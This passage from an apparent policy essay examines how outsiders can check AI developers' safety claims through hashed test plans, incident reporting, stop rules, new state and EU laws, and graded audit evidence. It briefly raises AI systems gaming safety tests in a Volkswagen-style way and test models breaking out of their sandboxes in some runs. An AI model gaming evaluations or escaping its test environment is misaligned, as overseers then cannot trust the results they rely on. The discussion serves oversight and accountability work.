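A developer can quietly drop a test that goes badly if nobody knew it was planned. Medicine dealt with this by having researchers register trials in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials (57%) published before 2000, when registration began, and in only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Other things about trials changed in those years, but part of the drop probably came from the fact that researchers could no longer wait until they had seen the data to choose which outcome to emphasise.

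An outsider could ask AI developers for a similar register that lists each planned safety test and the result that would count as failure. Developers could reasonably object that a detailed test of knowledge about biological weapons might help someone make such a weapon, and that a developer could train its next model on the published questions.

Publishing hashes, as Anthropic has done, may be a way round this. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write a different document with the same hash. By April 2026 Anthropic had found thousands of software flaws that it couldn't describe without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of the reports and promised to reveal each report within 135 days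 of telling the software's maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries.

Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash and hasn't changed it since, including the severity rating. The ledger could also embarrass Anthropic, because if criminals exploited a flaw whose hash was already there, the company couldn't deny having known about it.

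Outsiders can't learn anything about a document from its hash until the company releases the document, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so anyone who cares about timing needs an independent, dated copy of the page. A company could also publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later release only the flattering one. To guard against this, Anthropic keeps every hash in the ledger and marks the ones it withdraws. Outsiders should therefore track how many documents remain unreleased after their deadline.

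Developers could publish the hash of a safety test plan before running the test, and show the plan itself to a regulator. The plan would include the result that would count as failure.

### Incident reports that people are willing to make

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

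Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. NASA cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. Scientists who have had a laboratory accident often lack such a reason.

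These reports are voluntary, so they can't show how common a mistake is. Measuring the rate requires compulsory counting and a total. Anthropic did give a total for its break-ins, about one in 47,000 test runs, but its search had missed some records, so outsiders should also ask how reliable the counting was.

### Rules for stopping

Tse and colleagues distinguish red lines, outcomes that nobody should accept, from yellow lines, early signs that should trigger stronger precautions. They note that nobody has yet set thresholds specific to open-weight models. DeepSeek's December policy, with its separate approval for publishing weights, is an early attempt.

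A threshold does little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. An outsider can ask who has that authority, whether their pay depends on the release going ahead, and when somebody last stopped a release. Most drugs that enter trials never go on sale, which shows that a drug can fail. If a developer has approved every model it has tested, its models may all have been safe, or its approval may be a formality.

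Utah's trial of AI prescribing has rules that anyone can understand. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the state was letting Nolla Health's AI system issue new prescriptions for a short list of topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

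An outsider can use these numbers to work out what the checks can catch. A mistake that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. One that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. If the physician then checked one prescription in ten, a mistake that rare would turn up in the sample about once in 10,000 prescriptions. That detection rate is probably acceptable for acne creams but wouldn't be for heart drugs. An outsider should also ask how many mistakes would keep the trial at its present stage or send it back to an earlier one, because the number of patients alone isn't enough to decide when to relax the checks.

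### What the law requires so far

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of the evidence goes to officials, so the public has to rely on them to assess it.

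California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents (normally within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns. Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The report says California still needs better evaluators and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

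In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that follows the same template as those of California and New York but adds compulsory independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits will be annual, begin in January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law also creates confidential channels for employees with safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

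Latham & Watkins calls the Illinois requirement a compliance audit. Such an audit can show that a company did what it promised, but a company that promised little could pass. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, roughly what one AAL-2 audit costs. A developer that skipped its audit might therefore lose little money, though it would probably attract bad publicity and could pay up to $3 million the next time.

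Other states are moving to regulate the auditors themselves. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two California laws from September, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one that creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits in California, and that Virginia is studying licences for auditors. The coalition supports such audits and advised on the bills. There is no federal audit requirement yet, although OpenAI has endorsed a proposal for one, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

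### From bare assurance to audited record

The table ranks the evidence an outsider might receive, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assurance | Scientists for Science expressing confidence in 2014 | Almost anything |
| Specific promise, with names, dates or thresholds | DeepSeek's release policy | Nobody may keep it |
| Self-reported results with totals | Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,006 runs | The developer chose what to count and how |
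| Results that outsiders produced or can repeat | CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 | The tests may be weak or come too late |
| Measured catch rate | 54 of 63 planted flaws in DARPA's final | Real faults may be harder to find |
| Audited record over years, including releases that someone stopped | The FDA's review of drug trials | Rare, slow or unforeseen harms |

The order isn't strict, because a catch rate that a company measured on its own staff may be weaker evidence than one good test by an outsider. A claim may also have strong evidence for one condition and only an assurance for another. The condition with the weaker support then matters most, because all four have to hold.

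The White House's AI accord shows how the ranking works. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

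This promise is specific, so it ranks above a bare assurance. Anyone can ask the six companies on 1 January for the names of their auditors. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December could at best complete a short AAL-1 audit by the end of January, so the board committees would meet without results from a more thorough audit. The auditors may also start work before the companies have finished the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

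The pledge would rank higher if the companies named the auditors, stated the level of assurance and published at least a summary of the findings. It would reach the top only after several years, and only if the record included a release delayed or cancelled because of what an auditor found. Even then, it would cover six American companies and none of the Chinese developers that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

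### What checking costs and what it misses

Some evidence, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw, has to stay secret for a while, which leaves important decisions to whoever holds it. Schneier on Security objected in April that Anthropic was deciding alone which critical systems to defend first, and that people who "never had a say" would suffer from what it missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This reduces the number of people the public has to trust, but doesn't remove the need for trust.

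Organisations can also cheat on measures. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia found the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety tests proof against such deception. One protection is to run tests where the developer can't watch them or change the system. Incident counts are easier to distort, since staff may simply report fewer incidents if a manager rewards low numbers. Outsiders should be slow to punish an organisation whose count rises after it improves its reporting.

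Audits are also a much heavier burden for small groups. An AAL-1 audit would cost 6% to 12% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 million, but about 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. The Illinois threshold exempts small companies, but a small group can still publish a dangerous modified model. A rule based on what a model can do would apply to that group, but someone else would probably have to pay for the audit.

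Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lapse when those conditions change. An outsider should therefore check the date and version on any certificate.

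The hardest limit is that people design tests for the dangers they can imagine. A checklist written just before doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects, or before Anthropic discovered that its test models had internet access, might well have left out the problem. Outsiders can at least ask whether some testers have the time and freedom to follow up anything odd, as Andres Freund did when he investigated slow logins and found the xz backdoor.
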